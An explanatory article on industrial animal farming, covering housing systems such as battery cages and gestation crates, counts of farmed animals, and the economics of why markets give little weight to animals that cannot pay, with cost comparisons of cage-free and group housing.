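# Industrial animal farming as a market outcome for beings without purchasing power

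## What industrial animal farming is and how large it is

Industrial animal farming, also called factory farming, means raising animals in large numbers at high density, mostly indoors or in feedlots, to produce meat, eggs, milk or fish at low unit cost. It developed in the United States and Europe in the mid-twentieth century. It now supplies most of the world's chicken and eggs and a large part of its pork.

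The term "industrial animal farming" has no fixed legal or scientific meaning. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) uses the nearest official category, the American "concentrated animal feeding operation" (CAFO), which is a farm that confines animals for at least 45 days in a twelve-month period and holds more than a set number of them. The threshold depends on the animals' body size, so a medium-sized CAFO has 300 to 999 cattle or 37,500 to 124,999 chickens. It does not depend on floor space, so a barn of 500 cows falls in the same class whether it covers 500 square metres or 2,000. Some of the other criteria concern wastewater rather than animals. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, instead classifies pig systems as backyard, intermediate or industrial, and chicken systems as backyard, industrial egg or industrial meat.

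A farm's size is an imperfect guide to how its animals live. In *The economic standing of animals*, Leitzel and Shaikh point out that large confined operations protect animals from predators and bad weather and generally keep them fed and watered, and that a farm with fewer animals does not necessarily treat them better. They also think the extreme crowding in large operations causes severe welfare problems. Some systems confine animals much more closely than others.

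### The main housing systems

A battery cage, or conventional cage, is a small wire cage holding several laying hens. Before banning these cages in 2012, the European Union required at least 550 square centimetres per hen, less than a sheet of A4 paper, and a height of at least 40 centimetres over most of the cage, according to the rules reprinted in *Salmonella control in poultry flocks and its public health impact*. In *Frequency and Duration of Fecal Shedding of Salmonella Enteritidis*, researchers in the United States simulated commercial conditions by keeping six hens per cage, at 648 square centimetres each. In *Evaluation of physiological functions and production performance in laying hens*, a University of Tokyo team kept eleven hens in a cage 61 centimetres wide and 64 deep, or about 355 square centimetres each. European farmers may still use furnished cages, which provide 750 square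 centimetres per hen, a nest box, a perch and some litter, according to *Opinion of Belgian Egg Farmers on Hen Welfare*.

In cage-free housing, hens move about a barn or a multi-level aviary and may not have outdoor access. They live in groups of hundreds or thousands, with nests, perches and litter on different levels. The farm in *Perch use by laying hens in a commercial aviary* had 49,677 hens in one building, which arrived at 17 weeks of age and left at 78 weeks. Farms replace a flock when laying declines, so caged hens also usually have a working life of a year or somewhat more. Lewis Bollard, who led farm animal welfare work at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Patel in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence* that hatcheries kill about 8 billion male chicks of laying breeds a year on the day they hatch, because these chicks cannot lay eggs and grow too slowly to be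 worth fattening.

A broiler, a chicken bred and raised for meat, lives loose on the floor of a shed with thousands of others. It goes to slaughter at about six weeks, which faster-growing breeds have made possible. Growers measure crowding in kilograms of bird per square metre, because a flock that has ample room as day-old chicks fills the floor by its last week. *Animal Welfare and Food Safety Aspects of Confining Broiler Chickens to Cages* describes an experiment by Bokkers, de Boer and Koene, who photographed six-week-old broilers from above. In pens with 625 square centimetres per bird, a bird sitting idle covered 514 square centimetres, while one that stood and stretched covered 707, more than its share of the floor. The experimenters concluded that densities above 39.4 kilograms per square metre suppress normal behaviour. That density gives a 2.5-kilogram bird about 635 square centimetres,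 and many commercial flocks finish near it.

The gestation crate, or sow stall, holds one pregnant sow and is too narrow for her to turn around in. The stalls in *Comparison of the Productivity of Primiparous Sows Housed in Individual Stalls* measured 0.65 by 2.3 metres and held young sows averaging about 210 kilograms. The European Food Safety Authority's *Welfare of pigs on farm* describes the usual design as a metal enclosure with a trough at the front, a gate at the rear, and a concrete floor with slats and seldom any bedding. Worldwide, the crate is the main housing for sows throughout pregnancy, which lasts nearly four months, although EU law limits its use to the first four weeks after insemination. According to *Management factors affecting gestating sows' welfare in group housing systems*, producers in East and South-East Asia, the United States and South America keep using it because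 it costs little to build, makes insemination and individual feeding easy, and keeps sows from fighting.

Shortly before a sow gives birth, workers move her to a farrowing crate, which stops her from crushing her piglets. After weaning she goes back to the stall for the next insemination. *Global and Brazilian Scenario of Guidelines and Legislation on Welfare* recounts that where farms follow this cycle without a break, sows spend their entire productive lives, usually a few years, in these two small enclosures. Their offspring grow up in group pens indoors and go to slaughter at around six months.

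Beef cattle typically spend less of their lives in confinement than pigs or chickens. Many graze for months, and most in the United States then finish in a feedlot, a set of pens where they gain weight quickly on grain. They commonly stay there for a hundred days or more, with perhaps five to ten square metres per animal, and are usually slaughtered before the age of two. Fish farms hold fish in ponds, tanks or net pens, with no common standard for space. Crowding harms some species more than others, and some fish fight less at high densities. A farmed fish may live for some months or for several years, depending on the species.

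### Animals killed and animals alive

Two different numbers circulate for the size of the industry. One is the count of animals that slaughterhouses kill in a year, and the other is the count of animals alive on a given day. For a steady population the link between them is simple:

animals alive at one time ≈ animals killed per year × average length of life in years

When animals live only briefly, the number slaughtered each year can be much larger than the number alive at any one time. Leitzel and Shaikh report that the United States has more than 1.7 billion broilers alive at any one time and slaughters over 9 billion a year. Laying hens are kept for a year or more, so they make up a far larger share of living animals than of annual deaths. Estimating how much time animals spend in cages and sheds therefore requires the number alive.

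The latest worldwide slaughter total for land animals is 87.9 billion, for 2024, which the research group Faunalytics compiled from FAO data in *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The total rose by about 1.85 percent from the year before, while the human population grew by 0.87 percent. The great majority of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second, at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cattle combined. The FAO series behind such totals excludes chickens slaughtered in the egg industry and animals that die during production, according to Our World in Data's *Land animals slaughtered for meat, World, 1961 to 2023*. Bollard's 8 billion male chicks would be in addition to the total.

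*Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates* (Anthis and Anthis, 2019), the usual source for the number of farmed land animals alive at one time, estimates about 31 billion. That figure is several years old, and slaughter has grown since.

Farmed fish outnumber all of these animals. Governments report them to the FAO by weight, so researchers estimate the number of fish from the typical weight of each species at slaughter. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that 130 billion farmed finfish were killed in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The range is wide because a tonne may contain a few hundred large fish or many thousands of small ones. Fishcount's older estimate of the number alive, based on 2015 data, is 73 to 180 billion, which suggests an average life on the order of a year. The number killed rose nine-fold between 1990 and 2019. Faunalytics'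 *How Many Fishes Are Slaughtered Annually?* reports that tonnage grew only about 6.5 times over the same period, so the average farmed fish must have become smaller, and more fish are now killed per tonne. These figures exclude shrimp and other invertebrates.

### The share in industrial systems

No government publishes the share of its animals that live on factory farms. For the United States, the standard figure of 99 percent comes from *US Factory Farming Estimates* (Anthis, 2024), published by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation. It uses the 2022 Census of Agriculture, which sorts farms by number of animals, and counts every animal on a farm above a certain size as factory-farmed. The cut-offs are adapted from the Environmental Protection Agency's size classes for concentrated animal feeding operations (CAFOs). All large and medium farms count, and so, by assumption, do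 the biggest three quarters of small poultry farms. For chickens raised for meat, this sets the cut-off at 9,375 birds, a quarter of the 37,500 at which the medium class begins. The rule for mammals is stricter. The accompanying spreadsheet, *US Factory Farming Estimates (Animals Alive at Present)* (2024), describes these choices as best guesses, made because there is not enough data on how many smaller farms meet the legal criteria.

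| Animal | Alive in the US, 2022 | Cut-off (animals per farm) | Estimated industrial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens raised for meat | 1.74 billion | 9,375 | over 99.9% |
| Laying hens | 389 million | 2,250 | 98.3% |
| Turkeys | 97 million | 4,125 | 99.8% |
| Cattle | 88 million | 188 | 74.9% |
| Pigs | 74 million | 563 | 98.6% |

*For chickens raised for meat and turkeys, the census sorts farms by animals sold in the year, so the cut-off applies to sales.*

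The guesswork in the size threshold hardly matters for birds and pigs, because so few of them live on farms near it. Farms that sold at least 100,000 broilers in the year raised 99.6 percent of all broilers, and farms with 2,000 pigs or more held about 95 percent of pigs. For cattle, raising the threshold from 188 head to 500 would cut the share from 75 percent to 58. The method also uses only herd size, so it counts a ranch with 600 cows on open grass, and the cattle figure is best read as the share living in large herds. That figure barely affects the 99 percent total, which is a sound description of where most American farm animals live but mainly describes chickens, since they make up 89 percent of the land animals in the table.

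The evidence for the world figure is much weaker. Anthis and Anthis estimate that 74 percent of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish live in factory farms, for a combined share above 90 percent. They warn that the figure for land animals depends heavily on a number from the Worldwatch Institute, an environmental research group, and that the method behind that number is unclear. The figure for fish is based on a general judgement about conditions in fish farms, not a survey. Our World in Data finds three quarters plausible for land animals, reasoning that other countries farm less intensively than the United States.

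Most of the uncertainty about land animals concerns chickens in poorer countries. Chickens are over three quarters of the world's farmed land animals in the Anthis and Anthis estimate, and about 80 percent of rural households in developing countries keep poultry, according to FAO's *Gateway to poultry production and products*. There is no good count of the birds those households own. Backyard chickens also tend to live longer than broilers in sheds, so the industrial share of animals killed should be higher than the industrial share of animals alive. Our World in Data assumes that 90 percent of slaughtered chickens come from factory farms, which gives more than 60 billion factory-farmed chickens killed a year. It seems safe to say that most farmed land animals live in industrial systems, but nobody knows whether the share is 65 or 85 percent.

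### How production moved indoors

Before the 1920s farmers could not easily keep chickens inside all year, because without sunlight the birds ran short of vitamin D and their bones weakened. Vitamin supplements in feed solved this problem. After the Second World War farmers also began to mix antibiotics into feed, which reduced the infections that spread in crowded sheds and made animals grow faster. Hybrid maize and synthetic fertiliser made grain cheap enough to feed to animals that had once foraged for part of their food, and refrigeration let a few large slaughterhouses supply distant cities. Chickens moved indoors first and pigs followed. According to Bollard, each step with pigs created a problem that led to another step. Bored pigs bit one another's tails, so producers cut the tails off, then clipped teeth, then put sows in crates, then added drugs. These changes made meat very cheap.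 A broiler today needs only about two kilograms of grain for each kilogram of meat.

According to the FAO, world poultry meat output rose from 9 million tonnes in 1961 to 133 million in 2020, and egg output rose from 15 million to 93 million. Total meat production reached 374 million tonnes in 2024, 7 million more than the year before (FAO, *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024*, 2025). Developing countries account for most of the growth of recent decades. Asian egg production has nearly quadrupled in thirty years, and Asia supplied 88 percent of the increase in farmed fish between 1990 and 2019. In the United States, almost all chickens and pigs already live on large farms, and the industry is now changing mainly by becoming more concentrated. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026) finds that the trend towards fewer and larger farms has continued since the 2022 census.

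### Beings who buy nothing

The FAO lists greater purchasing power among the causes of this growth. Purchasing power is the ability to pay for what one wants, and so to influence what markets produce. When a family's income rises and it eats chicken three times a week instead of once, the extra money reaches a poultry company, which fills more sheds. A hen will go to some trouble to reach a nest box or a perch, but she has no money and can't make the farmer an offer for either.

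Animal welfare means how well or badly an animal's life goes for the animal itself. Hung (2026), in *Animal Welfare and Policy Risk Index (AWPRI)*, uses nearly the same definition: an animal's state as the animal experiences its own conditions. Welfare differs from productivity. A high egg yield or a low death rate may be evidence about welfare, but a farm can have both and still keep its hens badly.

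Economists usually measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to obtain something. Leitzel and Shaikh observe that farm animals therefore count in cost-benefit analyses of public policy only to the extent that humans care about them. They note that infants cannot pay for anything either. But we make reasonable guesses about what is good for a child, and a guardian acts on those guesses in court. Parents also spend money on their children, whereas a farm animal's owner earns a living by selling the animal or what it produces.

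Industrial animal farming keeps animals in cages and crates. This may be because the animals buy nothing in the market that organises their lives, but governments also subsidise parts of the industry and exempt much of it from cruelty laws, so the market may not be the whole cause. The European Union outlawed the battery cage even though hens have no purchasing power.

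## How an animal's welfare can affect a market without the animal paying

A hen has no money, but in a market her condition can still change what a farmer does in two ways. First, if a sick or frightened hen lays fewer eggs, the farmer loses income and so has a reason to keep her well. Second, people who do have money may act on their concern for her, as when a shopper pays more for eggs from uncaged hens or a farmer accepts a lower income because he dislikes cages. A legal ban like the European Union's also begins with people's concern, but it works through politics and binds even buyers who don't care.

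### Animals as resources

The British agricultural economist John McInerney put his profession's usual view bluntly in 1994, when he called animals "no more than resources employed in economic processes which generate benefits for people" (quoted by Bennett and Thompson in *Economics*). In *Animal welfare ethics economics and productivity* (2002), he reasons that people decide what counts as animal welfare and which animals it applies to, and that when a person's preference conflicts with an animal's, the person's prevails. He concludes that animal welfare is a part of human welfare, and that an animal's own state matters only as far as it matters to people. In *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (2016), he adds that nobody has a reason to make a change in husbandry that benefits only the animals, and that people pay for changes that help animals because doing so makes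 them feel better or less guilty.

McInerney is surely right about what affects a market. He also holds that an animal's welfare has only the value people assign to it. That is a philosophical claim, and facts about markets cannot settle it.

Joshua Frank made a similar observation in 2002, in a line that Boyle (2008), in *The Dog That Doesn't Bark*, quotes. The usual economic framework, Frank wrote, assigns "zero value to the welfare of any sentient life with no spending power". Zero here means zero direct value. A hen's welfare may still enter the accounts if she lays more eggs or if a buyer cares about her. Boyle expresses the difference in a formula:

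economic surplus = consumers' gain + producers' gain − α × animals' loss

The animals' loss is the harm they suffer, measured in money, and α is the share of that loss the economist chooses to count. Conventional analysis sets α at zero, while giving animals' interests equal weight would set it at one. Counting only people's distress about the animals puts α somewhere in between. Boyle expects that value to be lower than the animals' own interests would justify, because people put their own interests first when they conflict with the animals'.

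Some economists think the profession should count animals' welfare directly. *Directly Valuing Animal Welfare in (Environmental) Economics* (Carlier and Treich, 2020) argues that leaving out animals' pain is inconsistent, because economics took its method from the utilitarians, who counted it. Cost-benefit studies of welfare rules still usually count only what people would pay. Bennett and Thompson cite a study of the European Union's rules for broiler farms, which Britain's environment ministry reported in 2017. It estimated the costs by surveying producers and the benefits by asking citizens what the improvement was worth to them.

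### How far good treatment pays for itself

Farmers often say that profitable animals are happy animals, and Dawkins (2016) collects much of the evidence for this in *Animal welfare and efficient farming*. Lambs and piglets that die of cold or infection are a loss to the farmer as well as a welfare disaster. A farmer who has fed a chicken for weeks cannot sell it if it becomes too lame to reach food and water. Treating sheep for footrot improves their body condition and the growth of their lambs, and straw bedding for dairy cows can repay its cost by preventing foot disorders. Burns from wet litter lower the price of a chicken carcass, and ulcerated feet sell for less in East Asia, where there is a lucrative market for chicken feet. Pigs handled gently on the way to slaughter give better meat.

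Dawkins defines good welfare as an animal being healthy and having what it wants. Nearly all of the evidence above concerns health. A farmer may gain nothing from giving a healthy animal something else it wants, such as a nest or room to walk about. Some of the other benefits on her list, such as a lower risk of new human diseases, go mostly to the public and add little to the income of the farmer who pays for them. She also accepts that keeping more broilers in a given space brings higher returns, although more of the birds then become lame, bruised and scratched.

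McInerney draws the relation between welfare and productivity as a curve. Wild animals have some level of welfare and yield little for people. When farmers begin to feed them, shelter them and keep predators away, welfare and productivity rise together. Beyond a certain point, every further gain in yield reduces the animals' welfare, and eventually stress makes production collapse. McInerney calls the animals' welfare a "free good" for the farmer, which is why farmers overuse it. He expects farmers and shoppers who care only about cheap food to push welfare down to the legal minimum, a little above the level at which production collapses. He thinks the curve is steep near that end, so giving up a little yield could improve the animals' lives a good deal. No one has measured the curve, and he presents it as a way of thinking about the problem.

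### An invented barn

Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, tested the farmers' claim with a numerical example. They invented the numbers, but they were generous to the claim. In their barn a happier hen nearly always lays more, and the correlation between welfare and eggs per hen is 0.99. If S is the space per hen in square inches, the number of eggs she lays in a year is:

E = 4.667S − 0.01556S²

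A hen who can hardly move lays badly, so she lays more eggs when given more space, until she has so much room that she spends energy roaming and lays fewer. Laying peaks at 350 eggs, when she has 150 square inches (about 970 square centimetres). A similar formula for welfare, 4.7S − 0.014S², peaks at about 168 square inches. A farmer who wanted the most eggs from each hen would therefore give her enough space to bring her welfare within about one percent of its maximum.

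The farmer's income, however, comes from all the eggs in the barn. The barn has 50 million square inches of floor, so it holds 50,000,000 / S hens. An egg sells for $0.10 and a hen costs $1. That gives:

profit = (50,000,000 / S) × (0.10E − 1)

= 50,000,000 × (0.4667 − 0.001556S − 1/S)

More space per hen reduces profit through the term 0.001556S, because each square inch of floor yields fewer eggs. It also raises profit through the term 1/S, because the farmer buys fewer hens. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where these effects balance, 1/S² = 0.001556. For any pair of prices, the most profitable space is:

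S* = √(hen cost / (0.01556 × egg price))

If a hen costs $1 and an egg sells for ten cents, the most profitable spacing is about 25 square inches per hen. At 150 square inches, an extra hen adds about 350 eggs to the barn's output, because the other hens lay almost as many as before. As the barn fills, each new hen reduces the others' laying more. At S square inches per hen, she adds a net 0.01556S² eggs. The farmer gains by adding hens until spacing falls to about 25 square inches, where the next hen would add only ten eggs, which sell for the $1 she costs.

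| The farmer's aim | Space per hen (sq in) | Hens | Eggs per hen | Total eggs | Profit | Welfare per hen (% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest welfare per hen | 168 | 298,000 | 345 | 103 million | $10.0 million | 100 |
| Most eggs per hen | 150 | 333,000 | 350 | 117 million | $11.3 million | 99 |
| Most profit, $1 hen | 25 | 1.97 million | 108 | 214 million | $19.4 million | 28 |
| Most profit, $10 hen | 80 | 624,000 | 274 | 171 million | $10.9 million | 73 |

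*The top two rows assume a $1 hen.*

A farmer can therefore earn the most from unhappy hens even when happier hens lay more. In the most profitable barn with $1 hens, each hen lays less than a third of the eggs she could, but the barn holds six times as many hens as it would at 150 square inches per hen.

The last row of the table shows that the room a hen gets depends on how many eggs it takes to pay for her. If a hen costs $10, as much as a hundred eggs, the farmer stops adding hens much sooner, at about 80 square inches each. A higher egg price makes crowding worse because each extra egg is worth more. Doubling the price would cut the most profitable space per hen by nearly 30 percent. Paying more for eggs in general therefore doesn't help the hens in this barn, and shoppers would have to pay extra for eggs from hens with more room.

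### How close the barn is to a real one

A real hen's cost is much closer to ten dollars than to one. In *A Review of Recent Publications On Animal Welfare Issues*, Bell (2005) budgeted 43 cents for a dozen eggs from caged hens in the United States. He assumed 22 dozen eggs per hen each year, which brings the annual cost to about $9.50 a hen. Feed accounts for more than half of that. Housing and land, which the invented barn example counts as costs of the building, account for only about $1.20.

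The ten-cent egg is less realistic, because ten cents is close to the supermarket price of white eggs in 1996, which Bell gives as $1.23 a dozen, and McInerney estimates that farm costs make up no more than half of what shoppers pay. With a $10 hen and five cents an egg, the formula gives 113 square inches. American cages in 2011 gave each hen only 48 to 67, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better housing for hens may mean higher prices for eggs* (2011). The egg industry's website Incredible Egg gives 67 to 86 for conventional cages under the certification programme that covers most American production.

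Real farmers, then, have crowded their hens more than the formula would recommend at realistic prices. The most likely reason is that the invented curve is too low for crowded hens. On that curve, a hen lays 188 eggs a year at 48 square inches and 243 at 67, while Bell budgets 264 for a caged hen. If a crowded hen lays nearly as well as one with plenty of room, the farmer loses little by crowding her, and her output protects her even less than in the example.

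Lusk and Norwood acknowledge that their model leaves out a good deal else. It does not account for the size of a hen's body. At about 25 square inches (164 square centimetres) each, hens would have less than half the space in the Tokyo experimenters' cages and would not fit. The model also keeps the cost of a hen the same however tightly the farmer packs the barn, although disease and deaths might well raise it. And it keeps the price of an egg the same when the barn's output nearly doubles, which is reasonable for one farm but not if its competitors do the same.

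It is fair to treat floor space as fixed in the short run. In a trade-press article reproduced by Faunalytics (2015), the American egg industry explains that it phased in an increase from 48 to 67 square inches per white hen, with slightly more for brown hens, because it had nowhere else to put the birds and would have had to remove 21 percent of the flock to make the change in one step. Given time, farmers can build more barns, but space still costs money. Bell puts the investment in buildings and equipment at about $9 for a caged hen and $19 for one in a barn with two square feet per bird. Lusk and Norwood conclude more generally that when an input such as space, bedding, labour or medicine costs money, farmers will find it profitable to use less of it than the animal would prefer.

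In *Stocking density effects on turkey hen performance to 11 weeks of age*, Jhetam, Buchynski and colleagues (2022) raised female turkeys in identical rooms of 67.5 square metres at four densities, from 30 to 60 kilograms of bird per square metre. They gave every bird the same access to feeders and drinkers and adjusted the ventilation to keep the air similar across rooms. The most crowded birds were 2 percent lighter than the least crowded at the end. Net income per bird was CA$6.87 at the lowest density and CA$6.56 at the highest, a difference small enough to be chance. Income per room rose from CA$1,707 to CA$3,144 because the most crowded rooms held almost twice as many birds.

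At high density, more birds had sore feet and slight abnormalities of gait, and their blood showed more signs of stress. But deaths and culls from aggression were highest in the roomiest pens, at 0.68 percent of birds against 0.09 percent in the most crowded, perhaps because birds with more room were more active. Total deaths did not differ between densities. Jhetam and colleagues recommend a middle range of 40 to 50 kilograms. Their calculations omit labour, damage to equipment and carcasses that inspectors reject, which could reduce the financial advantage of crowding. But income was still rising at the highest density they tested, so the most profitable density on their figures may be higher still.

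### Concern that comes with money

In the invented barn, an egg sells for ten cents however the hen has lived. But if some buyers will pay more for eggs from hens with more room, a farmer may earn more by providing it. The extra cost can be small. Bell estimates that barn eggs cost 11.75 cents a dozen more to produce than cage eggs, or about $2.60 a year per hen. McInerney puts the farm's share of retail food prices at perhaps a quarter, so a 10 percent rise in farm costs would add only about 2.5 percent at the shop.

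Some evidence suggests that farmers can recover the cost of lower yields. *The Relationship between Animal Welfare and Farm Profitability*, a comparison of cage and free-range egg farms in China, found that free-range hens laid fewer eggs but brought in more income per 10,000 birds. A higher price for free-range eggs would explain this. But income per bird is the wrong measure for a farmer short of space, as with the turkeys. The free-range hens had more room and fewer mites but less space at the feeders and drinkers, and total welfare scores were about the same on both types of farm.

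Caring about animals has no effect on a market unless the person who cares also spends differently. McInerney stresses that people's stated wishes don't affect production without willingness to pay, and that markets give the rich more say than the poor over how farmers keep animals. Bennett and Thompson use the example of veal from crated calves. Someone who hates the crates but never eats veal has no purchase to withhold. Someone who eats veal but dislikes the crates can only stop buying it, unless a shop sells veal from calves that lived differently. Even people who could buy the better product may leave others to pay for it, since they can take comfort in the animals' improved lives whether or not they pay.

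People also pay for their own idea of the animal's welfare, which may be wrong. McInerney lists cartoon images and propaganda among the sources of these ideas, alongside scientific research. Bennett and Thompson describe an American ban on slaughtering horses, which people supported on ethical grounds. Some owners then abandoned horses they no longer wanted, and others sent them on long journeys to slaughterhouses in Canada and Mexico. The ban may have satisfied its supporters while making things worse for the horses. This example concerns a law, but shoppers can also misjudge what is good for animals.

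### Pets

Pets, like hens, have no purchasing power. Carlier and Treich give older figures of about 300 million pets in the United States, including 78 million dogs and 86 million cats. Many dogs get both food and veterinary care because their owners pay for them, so a lack of purchasing power is not enough by itself to result in bad treatment.

How much an animal's welfare affects a market depends on what the person with money is buying. A dog's owner wants its company, and a dog in pain or afraid of people is worse company. The owner also lives with the dog and can see how it is doing. Someone who buys a box of eggs never meets the hen, and the eggs taste much the same whether or not she had room to turn around. The farmer sees her every day, but he makes his living from the eggs. He may be fond of his hens, but any money he spends on their welfare comes out of the farm's income, and his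 competitors don't have to spend it.

An owner's concern is still unreliable protection, because it depends on one person's feelings and means and varies with the kind of animal. McInerney puts pets near the top of the scale of human concern, farm animals lower and vermin such as rats at the bottom, although all of them can suffer and none can pay. He also notes that people value dogs and cats more than hamsters.

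Even a dog's treatment can depend on how its owner makes money. A commercial dog breeder earns his income from selling puppies, and the buyers may never see the mother. If a larger kennel for her would not raise the price of her puppies, he has much the same financial reason to confine her as an egg farmer has to confine a hen.

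## Why one farm cannot raise welfare alone

An egg farmer who dislikes cages still has to compete with farmers who don't mind them. Lusk and Norwood accept that many producers care passionately about their animals, but argue that in a competitive market anyone who wants to stay in business has reason to adopt the most profitable methods.

### From a cheaper method to a lower price

Most eggs, chicken and pork are commodities. A packer grades eggs by size and quality, and will pay the same for a dozen of a given grade from any farm. If one farmer asks for more, the packer buys elsewhere. Each farm supplies too little of the total to affect the market price.

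That price can be far above or below what the eggs cost to produce. Ibarburu (2026), in *U.S. conventional egg cost of production and prices*, puts the cost of a dozen caged eggs at 79 cents in April 2026. A dozen was worth 22 cents to the farmer that month, compared with $7.40 in February 2025, when bird flu had made eggs scarce. Farm Bureau (2026), the American farmers' organisation, uses a different price series and gives 35 cents for April 2026, still less than half the cost.

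Egg production shows how a cheaper method spreads through such a market. Matthews and Sumner (2015), in *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*, found that a dozen eggs cost 67 cents to produce in cages and 91 cents in an aviary. Suppose that every farm keeps its hens in aviaries and eggs sell for 95 cents a dozen. The first farmer to install cages earns 28 cents a dozen instead of 4, so he expands and other farmers copy him. As more eggs reach the market, the price falls, perhaps to 70 cents, and the farmers with cages earn only about 3 cents a dozen. A farmer who has kept his aviary now loses 21 cents a dozen and can either buy cages or leave the business.

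The selling prices in this example are invented, and real farmers adopted cages long before modern aviaries existed, but it shows why the result doesn't depend on farmers being callous. The farmers who most dislike cages hold out longest and lose the most money, while shoppers get most of the saving. Agricultural economists call this process a treadmill because each farmer must keep adopting cheaper methods just to earn the same income.

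### Fraser's account of the move indoors

In the FAO's *An alternative interpretation*, David Fraser, a Canadian animal welfare scientist, used similar reasoning to explain the history of factory farming. He was answering what he calls the Standard Critique, which blames profit-seeking corporations and a decline in farmers' concern for animals. Fraser thinks low and unpredictable profits did more to harm animal welfare.

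In his account, refrigeration and road transport let a few large processors buy animals from a wide area, so farmers came to compete with thousands of others instead of just their neighbours. American farmers who raised pigs from birth to slaughter made about $21 a pig in the late 1970s, $7 in the 1980s and $4 in the 1990s. A family with 120 sows, selling 2,000 pigs a year, could earn about $42,000 in the 1970s but only $8,000 in the 1990s. Allowing for inflation, the family would have needed a herd roughly ten times as large to keep the same standard of living.

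Confinement required expensive buildings but saved labour and feed and reduced deaths. Farmers with little profit per animal also cut back on space, bedding and time spent with sick animals. Fraser is more confident that these cutbacks harmed animals than that large farms or confinement in themselves did.

He offers this as a hypothesis, and says that scarce labour, antibiotics, government policy and a taste for modern machinery also played a part. His profit figures come from one country, and they don't show whether low profits or confinement came first, since on the treadmill cheaper methods reduce profits by lowering the price. Low profits may have pushed farmers into confinement, which may then have kept profits low.

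### What it costs to take hens out of cages

Matthews and Sumner's figures come from a commercial farm in the United States that ran a cage house and an aviary on the same site for two flocks, with the same breed of hen and the same accounts.

| Cents per dozen eggs | Cages | Aviary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 42.5 | 43.6 | 1.1 |
| Young hens | 14.8 | 22.1 | 7.3 |
| Labour | 1.9 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
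| Buildings, equipment and land | 5.8 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| Energy and other | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 67.0 | 91.3 | 24.3 |

*Items may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Aviary eggs cost 36 percent more to produce than eggs from caged hens. Buildings account for the largest part of the gap, because the aviary house held far fewer hens per dollar spent on it. Workers in the aviary also had to collect eggs laid on the floor and check a wider area for dead and sick birds. By the end of the laying period, 13.3 percent of the aviary hens had died, compared with 4.8 percent of the caged hens. The higher death rate is a serious welfare problem as well as a cost, but deaths and lower laying together explain less than one cent of the seven-cent difference in the cost of young hens. Most of that difference arises because hens bound for an aviary have to grow up in one, which added $1.85 to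 the cost of each bird.

The comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat. The cage house held about 200,000 hens and the aviary 50,000, so the cage house spread its managers' time over four times as many birds. Matthews and Sumner calculated capital costs by assuming that interest and depreciation come to 10 percent a year. When they assumed 5 percent instead, the gap in total cost fell to 30 percent. The Coalition for a Sustainable Egg Supply, an industry-backed group, partly funded the research.

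Van Horne and Bondt (2023), in *Competitiveness of the EU egg sector, base year 2021*, estimate a smaller gap for north-western Europe, where eggs from barns and aviaries cost 21 percent more per kilogram than eggs from cages with 550 square centimetres per hen. Housing adds €1.38 per hen, labour €1.15 and feed €1.10. Egg trade associations commissioned this study too, but the Humane League, which campaigns against cages, puts the difference at 19 cents a dozen, which is similar to the American trial's figure.

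Some improvements are much cheaper. Furnished cages cost 5 percent more than conventional ones in the European estimate and 13 percent more on the American farm. Van Horne and Bondt also report that farmers earn the most when each hen has 350 to 400 square centimetres, so even the old European minimum of 550 cost them money.

### A sow barn with and without stalls

Schulz and Hadrich (2023), in *An Updated Economic Assessment of New Swine Gestation Facility Investment*, studied a farm that had recently built one barn with gestation stalls and another with group pens, and used the same breeding stock and feed suppliers for both. They updated the farm's records to current prices and used them to budget a new 6,400-sow barn of each type. In both budgets, newly weaned pigs sell for $47.25 each, because the buyer pays nothing extra for a pig whose mother lived in a group.

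| Dollars per weaned pig | Stalls | Group pens |
|---|---|---|
| Feed | 12.84 | 15.06 |
| Raising replacement sows | 4.24 | 5.44 |
| Labour, veterinary care and other running costs | 14.56 | 16.06 |
| Buildings, interest and insurance | 11.09 | 14.03 |
| Total cost | 42.73 | 50.59 |
| Price | 47.25 | 47.25 |
| Margin | 4.52 | −3.34 |

*The first three rows divide the study's annual costs by the number of pigs weaned.*

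A farmer who replaced a worn-out stall barn with group pens would go from earning $4.52 a pig to losing $3.34. These margins leave out the sale of old sows to slaughter, which brings in a little over $4 per weaned pig in either barn. With those sales included, the stall barn earns about $1.6 million a year and the group barn about $177,000. The group barn is still a bad investment. Schulz and Hadrich added up fifteen years of cash after tax and loan payments, discounted later years, and subtracted the down payment. They found a gain of $7.81 million for the stall barn and a loss of $1.52 million for the group barn.

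Productivity accounts for more of the cost gap between the barns than the building does. Grouped sows weaned 25.5 piglets each per year, and stalled sows weaned 28.5. If the grouped sows had weaned as many for the same total cost, each pig would have cost about $45.30, less than the selling price, and the gap would have shrunk by about two thirds. Part of the shortfall came from piglets dying before weaning, at a rate of 19.9 percent in the group barn and 15.8 percent in the stall barn. Sows nurse their piglets in farrowing crates in both designs, so housing during pregnancy may not be the cause. Sow deaths were also higher in the group barn, at 11 percent a year compared with 7 percent.

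This study covered one farm and went to the Pork Checkoff, the American industry's research and promotion programme. Schulz and Hadrich cite large reviews that found no consistent difference in productivity between stalls and groups. *Impact of Gestation Housing System on Weaned Pig Production Cost*, by Lammers, Honeyman and colleagues (2007), even found group housing cheaper. They priced group housing in hoop barns, which have a tarpaulin roof, natural ventilation and a deep bed of corn stalks. Extra feed and bedding added $1.43 per weaned pig, but cheaper buildings and lower energy bills saved more, so a pig cost $33.09 instead of $34.28. In an earlier trial, hoop-housed sows had borne 7.5 percent more live piglets per litter, which would bring the cost down to $30.61.

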